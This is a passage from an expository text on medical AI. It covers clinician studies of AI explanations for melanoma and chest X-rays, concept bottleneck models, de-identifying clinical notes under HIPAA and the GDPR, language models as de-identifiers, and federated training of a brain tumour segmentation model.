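Clinicians' balanced accuracy averaged 66.2% when they worked alone, 72.3% when they saw the system's diagnosis and 73.2% when they also saw its explanation. The first increase was clear, but the second could be due to chance. Compared with the diagnosis alone, the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. When the system was wrong, they agreed with it 63% of the time without explanations and 68% with them, an undesirable increase that may also be due to chance.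 Their trust did not depend on how certain the system was, averaging 6.95 on a ten-point scale when it reported strong evidence and 6.96 when it did not.

The explanations always came last, on lesions that almost everyone had already judged twice, so some of the added confidence may come from familiarity, which the design cannot separate from the effect of the explanations. In an eye-tracking follow-up published in 2025, the same group had 76 dermatologists judge 16 images and did find that the explanations improved accuracy, by 2.8 percentage points.

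Explanations in specialist vocabulary seem to suit specialists, since clinicians with more dermoscopy experience tended to benefit more from them. The group that was most accurate with the diagnosis alone rarely used a dermoscope, and its accuracy fell most when explanations were added.

The clinicians also ticked features themselves in the first round, so their reasons can be compared. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between two clinicians looking at the same lesion averaged 0.28, and the overlap between a clinician and the system averaged 0.27. The system therefore agreed with dermatologists about as much as they agreed with one another, which Chanda and colleagues describe as strong alignment. But both overlaps are low, and two clinicians choosing from the same 18 terms usually gave mostly different reasons.

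One of the dermatologists who labelled the images chose "melanoma simulator" for most nevi. Because the team kept every ticked feature, this became the system's most common explanation for a nevus, and many of the 116 participating clinicians disagreed with it. The clinicians trusted the system somewhat more when its reasons matched theirs for melanomas, but not for nevi.

### Concept bottleneck models

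The melanoma system is a simple case of a concept bottleneck model. Such a model works in two stages:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The first stage, *g*, scores an image *x* on a list of named concepts. The second stage, *f*, computes a diagnosis using only those scores. The concepts are called a "bottleneck" because everything that affects the diagnosis must pass through them. In the melanoma system, *f* counts features. More often, it is a weighted sum learned from data, so a reader can see that, for instance, grey patterns have more weight than black dots.

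A user can also correct the model, which a heatmap does not allow. Suppose the model scores grey patterns at 0.9, white lines at 0.4 and everything else near zero, and counts any feature above 0.5. It finds one melanoma feature and reports a nevus. If the dermatologist clearly sees white lines, she can set that score to 1, which raises the count to two and changes the diagnosis to melanoma.

Developers can train the two stages separately or together. Joint training minimises the diagnosis error plus a multiple of the concept error. A small multiple usually favours accurate diagnoses over concepts that mean what their names suggest.

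### An annotation budget

The first stage needs concept labels, and their cost is easy to estimate:

$$\text{hours} = \frac{\text{images} \times \text{raters} \times (\text{seconds to look} + \text{concepts} \times \text{seconds per concept})}{3600}$$

Chanda and colleagues do not report how long labelling took. They told participants that the first round, which also involved ticking and outlining, would take up to 30 minutes for 15 lesions, or two minutes each. Allowing 30 seconds to look at each image and five seconds for each of 18 features also gives two minutes. At that rate, the dermatologist who labelled every image would have spent about 120 hours, or three full working weeks, and the other 13 about seven to ten hours each. The total is between 200 and 250 hours, perhaps less because the labellers already knew the diagnoses. PUFF, the lung program of the 1970s, needed far less of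 its expert's time.

| Project | Images | Raters per image | Concepts | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 3,611 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Roughly the melanoma study | 3,611 | 2 | 18 | 241 |
| A third rater | 3,611 | 3 | 18 | 361 |
| A larger collection | 10,000 | 3 | 18 | 1,000 |
| A larger collection and a longer list | 10,000 | 3 | 40 | 1,917 |

A hospital could find 241 hours for one disease if it considered the work important. The last row amounts to nearly a year of full-time work for one dermatologist, and that time would be needed again for every new disease.

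Using one rater instead of two would halve the labeling cost, but dermatologists' reasons overlap so little that the labels would record one person's habits. Even two raters are barely enough, because there is no majority when they disagree. Using fewer images would leave too few examples of rare lesions. Chanda and colleagues make this criticism of two earlier systems, which had concept labels for 1,023 lesions and 554 images.

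Testing also requires experts. The second round took each participant 10 to 12 minutes, and if the third took about as long, the 116 participants spent roughly 100 hours in total on the three rounds. In return, the team offered to credit them as collaborators in the paper.

### Concepts without experts

Using language models can avoid most of this cost, because dermatologists do not have to label the signs in each photograph. A developer can get a list of the visual signs of melanoma from a language model within seconds. A second model, trained on captioned pictures, scores how well each sign matches each photograph. A weighted sum of these scores, with learned weights, then gives the diagnosis.

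But a language model draws its list from text about melanoma written for many purposes, so the list may include itching or a family history, which no photograph shows. The scoring is a bigger worry. A score named "polymorphous vessels" may track redness in general, and a dermatologist can't tell from the name alone. Checking this requires expert labels on a sample of images. Two dermatologists labelling 200 images at the rate above would need about 13 hours, far less than the 241 hours, but people may be tempted to skip the labelling because the system works without it.

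Concept scores can also carry information beyond what they are named for, which researchers call concept leakage. The scores that reach the second stage are usually numbers between 0 and 1, so they can encode more than whether a feature is present. Suppose many melanoma photographs contain a ruler. In joint training, the network may learn to add 0.05 to its score for grey patterns whenever a ruler appears, because this improves the diagnosis. The dermatologist sees "grey patterns, 0.85" and cannot know that part of the score comes from the ruler. This makes the error harder to spot than one in a heatmap, although the explanation looks better.

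Converting the scores to yes or no before the second stage prevents most leakage, and training the stages separately means the first stage is not rewarded for leaking information. The melanoma system does both, since it counts detected features and trains only on the dermatologists' labels. Some hidden information could still get in through the labels, because the dermatologists knew each diagnosis when they marked the features. Hiding the biopsy results from them would have been a cleaner design, though it would have led to some wrong guesses.

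Chanda and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which more labelling would not remove. Their method needs an agreed descriptive vocabulary, and some diagnoses have none. Prostate cancer has Gleason scoring, a standard way of grading tissue samples, but there is no diagnostic guideline for what dermatologists see through the dermoscope, even for telling melanoma from nevi. They use two rival vocabularies, one metaphorical and one descriptive, and choosing either may alienate doctors who learned the other. Where a profession has not agreed on how to describe what it sees, hiring more of its members to label images will mostly produce more disagreement. The team also accepts that a network steered towards human features loses some of its ability to find patterns that people have missed.

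### How often clinicians test explanations

Few developers involve clinicians as much as this team did. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (Barki, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of studies of explainable AI in cancer excluded clinicians. Its abstract credits "systematic reviews", but the figure comes from a single review of 69 studies, *Decoding the black box* (Mohamed and colleagues, 2025). According to Barki and colleagues, 73% of the studies left clinicians out of designing the system and 87% did not assess the explanations rigorously.

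The 83% is better read as the share of studies that left clinicians out of at least one of two stages, since the abstract says studies excluded them "from development or evaluation". It can't be the share that had no clinicians at all, because those studies would also have left clinicians out of the design, and only 73% did that. This is still a poor record, but up to about a quarter of the studies did involve clinicians in the design.

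Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations from medical imaging AI. At the last stage of selection they kept 51 papers and dropped 90, mainly because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. These numbers suggest that 36% of papers included clinician testing. The true share is probably lower, because the search terms included words for physicians and surveys, which made papers without such testing less likely to turn up.

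The 51 studies had a median of 10 participants, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Thirty-seven studies used heatmaps or similar methods and six used concept-based explanations, two of them with concept bottleneck models. Ud Din and colleagues report a total of 861 clinicians, but this appears to include the 118 participants in the largest study, who were not medical experts. That study is also the review's strongest evidence for counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the diagnosis to change.

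Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge that their own review has the gap they criticise. Their team lacked clinicians from many of the specialties the review covered, and the domain experts joined too late to help plan it. They warn that their judgements of clinical relevance may therefore reflect a technical point of view. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to help screen papers and extract data, and people checked the results.

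Other reviews differ on how often AI explanations have been tested in practice. Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 62 studies and reported that none had evaluated clinicians' trust or the usability of explanations in real settings. Ud Din and colleagues found four that tested explanations in real or nearly real care, one of them from 2020, so the number found depends partly on where reviewers look. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* examined 20 studies of scans at the bedside or in local clinics. Fifteen did not mention explainability, and none checked whether clinicians understood an explanation.

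### Explanations of wrong answers

Explanations matter most when the AI is wrong, because a good one should let the clinician notice the error. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of this idea with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a model the team had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

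One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The heatmaps did point to the problem by highlighting irrelevant features of the X-ray, such as the low bone density that comes with age, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account of the study.

Clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right without AI. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps reduced the loss from the biased models by about 2 points, with a plausible range from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain. They may have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have offset the 11.3-point drop.

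To catch the bias, a clinician had to see that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density was a proxy for age, and conclude that the model was using age to diagnose pneumonia. Jabbour also said later that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A concept model would let clinicians skip some of these steps if age were one of its listed concepts. If age were not listed, the same bias could affect the score for a plausible concept, such as cloudy lungs.

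The next table compares these results with those from the melanoma study and a 2024 test in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI scans. For the Michigan study, the figures with AI are the baseline plus or minus the changes above.

| Test | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma or nevus | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Brain tumour grade | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
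| Respiratory failure, accurate model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

In every row, the explanation makes a difference of about one or two points, and the AI's advice makes a larger one, for better or worse. The distinction matters for reading the review by Ud Din and colleagues, who count 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions. One of their examples is the brain tumour study, which found a rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that rise came from the AI without any explanation. When the explanations led neurosurgeons to change their decisions, nearly a third of the changes were for the worse.

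Several other trials in the review found no benefit or some harm. In a 2025 study, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. Forty-five emergency physicians who had heatmaps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic did not change their diagnoses. In a 2023 study, 92 radiologists relied too much on wrong suggestions even though people had designed the explanations by hand, which rules out the faults of automatic heatmaps as the cause. One possible reason, from an eye-tracking study, is that physicians did not look at the explanations any more closely when the AI's advice was unsafe.

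Explanations in clinical terms have not so far stopped clinicians from trusting wrong predictions. In a test with six clinicians, scores for named attributes, shown with typical example images, raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the way a persuasive explanation can lead people to trust bad advice. The ten clinicians in that study went along with the AI's predictions 86% of the time.

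Concept explanations did better on other measures. In a trial across six hospitals, 46 clinicians reviewed explanations of fetal ultrasound scans based on anatomical landmarks and image quality, and judged them useful about three-quarters of the time. Seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with interactive concept explanations, whereas ten others in a separate prostate study rated heatmap-style explanations as poor on every measure. Usefulness ratings are weak evidence, though, because 27 eye doctors in another study in the review often understood explanations less well than they believed.

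The designs that worked best against over-reliance gave clinicians evidence to weigh. One showed 16 readers similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Another gave ten clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and brought their trust closer in line with the AI's reliability. Both studies were small and came from the same research group. Still, asking doctors to choose between two arguments seems more promising than asking them to approve one.

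Measuring the effect of explanations reliably would take many more clinicians. Even with 457 participants, the Michigan team could not rule out that heatmaps reduced the damage from a biased model by seven points, or that they slightly increased it. A study with ten participants, the median in the imaging review, has almost no chance of detecting an effect of one or two points. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice, and none followed clinicians over time or measured whether patients did better.

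## Removing patient identities from clinical notes

The Heidelberg team labelled photographs from a public collection, so privacy rules did not keep dermatologists from seeing them. Clinical notes are harder to share. A doctor's note on an admission may give the patient's name, a daughter's phone number and the date of the last scan in the same paragraph as the symptoms and the reasons for treatment. The hospital usually has to de-identify such notes before outside clinicians can label them or researchers can train a model on them. Judging whether the hospital has de-identified them well enough takes a specialist, who may be neither a clinician nor a machine-learning engineer.

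### Two routes under US law

The main US law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR), a federal rule implementing it, gives hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify a record.

Under the Safe Harbor route, the hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. The list also covers every place smaller than a state, every date except the year, and exact ages over 89. The hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code (the US postcode) if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The last kind is a catch-all, "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The hospital must also not know of a way to identify someone from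 what remains.

Even this route involves some judgement. Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services gives the example of a patient whose record lists the occupation "former president of the State University". Occupation is not on the list of identifiers, but the hospital has to remove this one because it obviously points to one person. A note that says only "Newark, NJ", with no sign of whether the patient lives there or had a car accident there, may stay unchanged. Doctors' names may stay too.

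The other route, Expert Determination, requires an expert with knowledge of and experience with accepted statistical and scientific methods for making information non-identifiable. Using those methods, the expert must determine that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. HHS requires no degree or certificate, but it would review the expert's training and experience in an investigation. It also sets no number for "very small." After either route, HIPAA's privacy rule no longer covers the data, and the hospital does not have to make the recipient sign a contract.

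Nobody seems to have counted these experts. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS), which advises HHS, reported in *Recommendations on De-identification of Protected Health Information under HIPAA* (2017) that too few were available for hire. It said organisations use Safe Harbor more because of this shortage and the higher cost of hiring an expert, even though an expert can fit the method to the data. The committee asked HHS to define the minimum skills an expert needs, but the HHS guidance, last reviewed in February 2025, still doesn't define them.

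Privacy Analytics, which sells expert determinations, claims in *HIPAA Expert Determination and De-Identification-as-a-Service* to have trained "hundreds" of practitioners, the closest thing to a headcount. In *On De-Identification*, Chester, an executive at the company, warns that a shortage pushes organisations towards Safe Harbor, lets unqualified people make determinations, or leaves data unused. The company profits from demand for experts, but the advisory committee had no such interest and also found a shortage. Its size is unclear, partly because an occupation with no entry qualification is hard to count.

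### How an expert assesses one record

Suppose a hospital wants to send a university the record of a 43-year-old woman with a rare inherited liver disease, who lives in a county of 12,000 people. In this invented example, the disease affects one person in 25,000, the state has six million people, and ages are spread evenly from 0 to 79.

Following the HHS guidance, the expert first considers which details are stable. The woman's birth date and inherited disease will not change, but her blood glucose will be different tomorrow, so an outsider could hardly use it to find her. Her ZIP code is in between, since she may move.

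The next step is to identify which stable details appear elsewhere with a name attached. Voter lists and birth, marriage and death registers contain names and demographic details. Diagnoses are not usually public, but *Participation in patient support forums* warns that rare-disease patients post their treatment stories in open forums, where outsiders may be able to link them to their condition. The expert should therefore treat this diagnosis as public. A statistician might not know about the forums, but a liver specialist or a patient group probably would.

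Finally, the expert estimates how many people share the details. The county has 150 people of each age, 75 of them women, so a ten-year age band includes 750 women.

| Details released, besides sex | Women matching on age and place | Of those, women with the diagnosis released |
|---|---|---|
| Full birth date, county, exact disease | 1 | 1 |
| Ten-year age band, county, exact disease | 750 | 1 |
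| Year of birth, state, exact disease | 37,500 | 1 or 2 |
| Ten-year age band, state, exact disease | 375,000 | about 15 |
| Ten-year age band, county, "chronic liver disease" (2% of people) | 750 | about 15 |

Making her age less precise does not hide her while the record still includes both her county and her disease. The third row is roughly what Safe Harbor allows, and almost no other women match it. The last two rows each hide her among about 15 women, one by leaving out the county and the other by leaving out the name of the disease. A researcher studying the disease needs the first of these versions and a health department planning clinics needs the second, so the choice depends on how the record will be used.

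This approach, which privacy specialists call k-anonymity, requires every released record to match at least *k* people. HHS sets no universal value for *k*, because the right one depends on who receives the data and what they already know. Suppose three of the 15 women are in the hospital's file. A neighbour who knows the patient went to that hospital has a one-in-three chance of picking her record. Someone who doesn't know whether she is in the file has a chance nearer one in 15.

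Bradley Malin, a Vanderbilt University computer scientist who helped draft the HHS guidance, calls these "prosecutor" and "journalist" risk. A third measure, "marketer" risk, is the average over all records, so it can be low even when one patient's risk is high. Malin suggests considering all three and weighting each by how likely its scenario is (*Prepared Statement of Bradley Malin, Ph.D*, 2016).

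*Improving HIPAA De-identification Public Policy* (Barth-Jones, 2016) lists estimates that 87%, 63% or 28% of Americans are identifiable from their five-digit ZIP code, full birth date and gender. With only year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code, the figure falls to about 0.04%. A unique record still has to be matched to a source that contains names, and some such sources are easier to obtain than others. According to HHS guidance, North Carolina's voter list was free while Wisconsin's cost over $15,000, so the same data could be riskier in North Carolina.

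HHS had an academic team try to identify people in 15,000 Safe Harbor records using public records bought from a commercial broker. According to Malin, the team correctly identified two. Hospital discharge data from Washington State had no names or addresses but did give the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that news reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records in that data. The two results are compatible because the Washington search started from people already in the news and the data had not been through Safe Harbor. The 15,000-record test predates language models that can search the web, so its low rate may not hold now.

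### Marking the identifiers in a note

Group sizes are easiest to calculate when the details are in table columns. In a note, any detail may identify the patient. Malin gives the example of a remark that a patient is married to the deacon of the local church, in a region where only one church has a deacon. No standard list of identifiers includes such a detail. NCVHS noted that narrative text makes up most of a medical record and is the hardest part to de-identify.

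Developers of automatic tools need notes in which people have already marked the identifiers. i2b2, a US research programme, released the best-known set for a competition in 2014. *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records* reports that the set contains 28,867 identifiers in 1,304 records of 296 patients. Dates make up 43% of them and patients' names under 8%. The annotators also marked 4,797 doctors' names and 413 professions, neither of which Safe Harbor lists.

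Amber Stubbs and Özlem Uzuner, who led the i2b2 annotation, reported in 2015 that two people marked the identifiers in each record before the team resolved disagreements and proofread the result. Measured against that final version, the annotators' average F1 score was 0.927. F1 combines the share of identifiers a person found with the share of that person's marks that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The annotators' score is far higher than the 0.28 overlap between dermatologists' reasons in the melanoma study. The measures differ, but marking a date is also easier than deciding whether a mole has grey patterns.

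People working alone can miss many identifiers. In a test cited by Franck Dernoncourt and colleagues in 2017, 14 clinicians each searched hospital notes for identifiers and found between 63% and 94% of them. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* (Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared different ways for two annotators to mark Australian pathology reports. Starting from machine-made marks cut the time drastically, but the result was less reliable than when one annotator checked another's work.

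Marking every identifying detail by hand is impractical for a large collection. Dernoncourt and colleagues estimated that one person would need 5,000 hours to read the 100 million words in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, at 20,000 words an hour. They put the cost at $250,000 and doubled it to allow for a second reader. *Privacy-Preserving Predictive Modeling* reports that human de-identification of MIMIC-III required over 5,000 hours and $500,000, but this appears to be the same estimate, which later writers reported as an actual expense.

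For the next version, described in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) instead ran two programs over the notes, one based on rules and the other a neural network. They replaced anything that either program flagged with three underscores, then had people review the results. Diagnosis labels came from the hospital's billing process, in which trained coders read the signed notes and assign codes.

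### Who may read the notes

A person has to see identifiers to mark them, so work on original notes is mostly restricted to hospital staff and contractors. HIPAA requires hospitals to limit even their own staff to the records their jobs require. A hospital cannot simply send the files to a willing specialist elsewhere.

Removing patient identities allows more people to label clinical notes, but access is still restricted. Anyone who wants to use MIMIC-IV must complete a course on research with human participants and sign an agreement not to share the data or try to identify patients. A clinician in another country can meet these conditions, but a researcher cannot post the notes on the crowd-work site used to label ImageNet, because each labeller has to qualify individually.

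Agreements like this often rule out language models that run on another company's computers. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes a way to work within this limit. Burkin, an independent researcher, ran every model that read the notes on one workstation. An AI assistant helped write the code, but it received only counts, error rates, and Burkin's descriptions of the tool's mistakes. He read the mistakes himself and used fictional examples to describe them. This follows the rules, but it requires the one person allowed to see the errors to understand both the notes and the software.

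### What disappears with the names

Safe Harbor removes every part of a date except the year. One of MYCIN's chains of reasoning linked steroids to weakened defences and then to meningitis, and a model cannot give that reason if the record no longer shows whether the steroids came before the infection. MIMIC-IV shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount, which keeps the intervals between them. Malin points out that shifted dates can conflict with outside events, such as the date a drug came off the market, and in 2016 was unsure whether they satisfied Safe Harbor.

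Safe Harbor also removes detail about age by putting everyone aged 90 or over in one group. The pneumonia model's predicted risk fell after age 100, and a physician decided to flatten that part of the curve. With Safe Harbor data, nobody could have seen the fall or debated it.

Johnson and colleagues also deleted the Social History section from MIMIC-IV's discharge summaries because they considered it irrelevant to medical care and a re-identification risk. But doctors usually use this section to record smoking, drinking, work and whether the patient lives alone. A model of lung disease trained on these summaries can use smoking in an explanation only where a doctor mentioned it elsewhere. A chest physician reading the explanation might think the model had overlooked smoking, when the information had been deleted from the data.

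Software also deletes medical terms by mistake. On the notes that Palacios and colleagues used, a general-purpose name finder combined with simple rules wrongly removed text 7,832 times because it mistook drugs, diagnoses and parts of the body for names. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of language models for this task, warns that incorrect de-identification may change clinically relevant facts. A post-hoc method such as LIME can then list only the words that remain. It may also find that the blanks influence the model, for instance if patients transferred from other hospitals have more of them. Differential privacy limits what a trained model reveals about any one patient, but it doesn't make the original notes safe for an outside clinician to read.

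### Language models as de-identifiers

Palacios and colleagues tested eight language models at Texas Children's Hospital on 100 notes about children with cancer, in which three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed best overall, missing 211 identifiers, or about two per note. Burkin's toolkit, DeidSharp, combines a smaller language model with fixed rules and, in some versions, a model trained on clinical notes. One version is meant to miss as few identifiers as possible, and another is meant to avoid removing ordinary text.

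| System | Notes | Identifiers found | Removals that were real identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Children's cancer | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Children's cancer | 98.3% | 69.8% |
| TiDE, an earlier Stanford system | Children's cancer | 75.9% | about 80% |
| DeidSharp, set to miss little | Nursing | 98.9% | about 54% |
| DeidSharp, set to spare text | Nursing | 96.5% | 83.2% |

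The two sets of notes differ, so the scores are comparable only within each set. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to TiDE, which normally receives a list of each patient's known identifiers but did not here. Of the language-model systems in the table, the one that found more identifiers in each set also made more wrong removals. Nearly half of what DeidSharp's more cautious version removed was harmless.

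Of Claude's 211 misses, 61 were identifiers that only mean something locally, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its buildings. HIPAA's list alone gives a model little reason to remove them. After the researchers named four kinds of local identifier in the instructions, these misses fell to 13. But the model also removed more clinical text, and the share of its removals that were correct fell from 88% to 81%. Adding examples of what to leave alone raised this share to 83%. Having one model check another did no better overall than a single pass with good instructions.

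The models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, although the annotators had been trained to look for local identifiers. An expert checked 49 of these and confirmed that all were identifiers the annotators had missed. Those 49 came from the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most, so the result may not hold for the other items. Checking only the disagreements takes an expert far less time than rereading every note.

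When Burkin asked the language model to double-check the identifiers it had found, it wrongly rejected about a quarter of the real ones. On discharge summaries built from MIMIC-IV, DeidSharp's more cautious version still missed 4.7% of identifiers, or nearly three per summary. Most of these were names Burkin had invented to fill blanks where the surrounding text gave little clue to what had been there. The answer key contained only what the MIMIC team's own process had removed, so the test could not detect identifiers that process had missed.

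Hospitals can make missed names less dangerous by replacing the names they do find with invented ones, so that a real name left behind looks like another fake. In tests that Malin reports, readers did no better than chance at telling the real names from the fakes. People still have to read a sample of notes to measure how many names were missed. At the reading speed that Dernoncourt and colleagues assumed, reading 100 notes as long as those in Texas would take about eight or nine hours. That is practical, but it only estimates the error rate and does not find the misses in the notes that nobody reads.

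### The European test

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats data as personal if they relate to someone who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and technology involved. It has no list of 18 identifiers. Hospitals often pseudonymise data, replacing names with codes and keeping the key separately. It was long disputed whether coded data are still personal when held by someone without the key.

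The EU's Court of Justice addressed this on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, partly because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

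The Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If a recipient cannot reverse the coding or reasonably identify people in some other way, such as by cross-checking, the data may not be personal for that recipient. They remain personal for whoever holds the key. The duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when the organisation collects the data, and depends on that organisation's position rather than the recipient's. The SRB therefore should have named Deloitte as a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

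The case arose under the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the general regulation. A hospital that sends coded notes to a university would therefore still hold personal data and would generally have to tell patients about the university. The university might not hold personal data, depending on its staff, its other datasets and the notes themselves. Like HIPAA's expert route, this test depends on whether a particular recipient could identify patients, so it requires similar expertise. Free text makes the test harder to pass, because replacing names with codes can leave in identifying details, such as a remark about the deacon's wife.

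The Court also held that a person's opinions are, by their nature, information about that person. Clinical notes are full of doctors' opinions, so removing every trace of the patient may still leave personal data about the doctor, whose name HIPAA lets a hospital keep in the notes.

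## Training a brain tumour model across hospitals without pooling data

De-identified notes still have to leave the hospital, and many hospitals cannot or will not send patient data out. In 2022 an international consortium trained a model to outline glioblastoma on MRI scans using federated learning, in which hospitals share model updates instead of patient data. Glioblastoma is the most common malignant tumour that starts in the brain, but it affects only about three people in 100,000, so a single hospital rarely sees enough patients to train a model that works at other hospitals.

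### Averaging models instead of pooling scans

The method came from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for phones. A server sends the current model to the participants. Each trains it further on its own data and returns the changed weights, and the server averages them:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

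Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the weights that participant *k* returns in round *t*, *n<sub>k</sub>* is its number of training examples, and *n* is the total across all *K* participants. A hospital with 300 patients therefore counts three times as much in the average as one with 100. The server sends out the average and the next round begins.

McMahan and colleagues also listed conditions that make a task best suited to the method, including that labels arise naturally as people use the device. A phone can learn to predict the next word because its owner then types it. With brain scans, someone has to create the label by drawing the edge of the tumour.

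### The 2022 study

In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) reported a study of 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Sixteen of those sites had already contributed 231 patients' scans to a public collection, which the team used to train a starting model. The other 55 sites, with 6,083 patients, took part directly. The team kept six of these, with 590 patients, out of training to test the model on unfamiliar hospitals. The remaining sites each held back a fifth of their patients for testing, so the final model learned from roughly 4,600 patients at 65 sites.

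The model outlines three nested regions. The innermost, the enhancing tumour, appears bright on scans after an injection of contrast dye. The tumour core also includes dead tissue and is the region that matters for surgery. The whole tumour also includes the surrounding swelling and infiltrated tissue, which matters for radiotherapy.

Each site prepared its own scans with software from the central team. The software removed identifying details from the files, aligned every scan to a standard brain, and cut away the skull and other tissue from which someone might reconstruct a face. Up to three existing programs, trained on public scans, then drew the outlines, and the software could merge their results. Neuroradiology experts at the site were to correct the outlines by hand, following a written protocol with pictures and a list of common mistakes. The team also held interactive training sessions.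 In a later survey, 96% of the training sites called the documentation on preparing data essential and thought annotations might have been inconsistent without it.

Starting from the same programs probably made the sites' outlines more alike. It may also have left the same mistakes in many outlines, since a busy radiologist can easily accept one that looks about right. Machine-made marks caused a similar problem in the Australian pathology project.

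To score the model, the team used the Dice score, the overlap fraction from the melanoma study, in which 1 is a perfect match.

| Region | Public starting model | Gain at the training sites | Gain at the six unseen sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Tumour core | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

These gains appear to be relative, so the score for the tumour core rose from 0.62 to about 0.82. The paper's abstract gives a gain of 23% for the whole tumour instead of 16%. The 16% figure is probably right, because the three gains then average about 25%, the overall gain that *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* reports for the study.

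The starting model had learned from only 185 patients, so the comparison shows how more data can improve a model. It doesn't compare federated training with pooling. In earlier simulations, members of the same team had found that federated training matched pooled training almost exactly on this task.

More data also stopped helping fairly early. A preliminary model built with 2,471 patients scored about as well on outside patients as the final one, which used more than twice as many. So did a combination of four models that the largest sites had each trained alone, starting from the public model. All four sites were cancer centres with laboratories specialising in brain tumour research. Pati and colleagues point out that one expert's repeated outlines of the same tumour differ by about 20%, and two experts' outlines differ by about 28%. The preliminary model's errors were already within that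 range, so the outlines were too inconsistent to show much further improvement.

### Two hospitals with different habits

Radiologists have to judge where the tumour core ends, because some parts of a tumour don't take up the dye and look much like the infiltrated tissue around them on a scan. Suppose North Hospital has 300 patients, and its radiologists draw the edge 2 mm outside the area brightened by the dye. South Hospital has 100 patients, and its radiologists draw the edge 10 mm outside that area to include tumour they believe has not taken up the dye.

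The shared model has a single weight, the distance from the bright area to the edge, which starts at 6 mm. In each round, each hospital's local training moves the weight halfway towards the distance that hospital usually uses.

| Round | Weight sent out | North returns | South returns | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.25 | 7.25 | 4.25 |

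The weight settles at 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4, a compromise based on the number of patients at each hospital. The hospitals disagree about anatomy, and no radiologist at either one would draw the edge where this compromise puts it.

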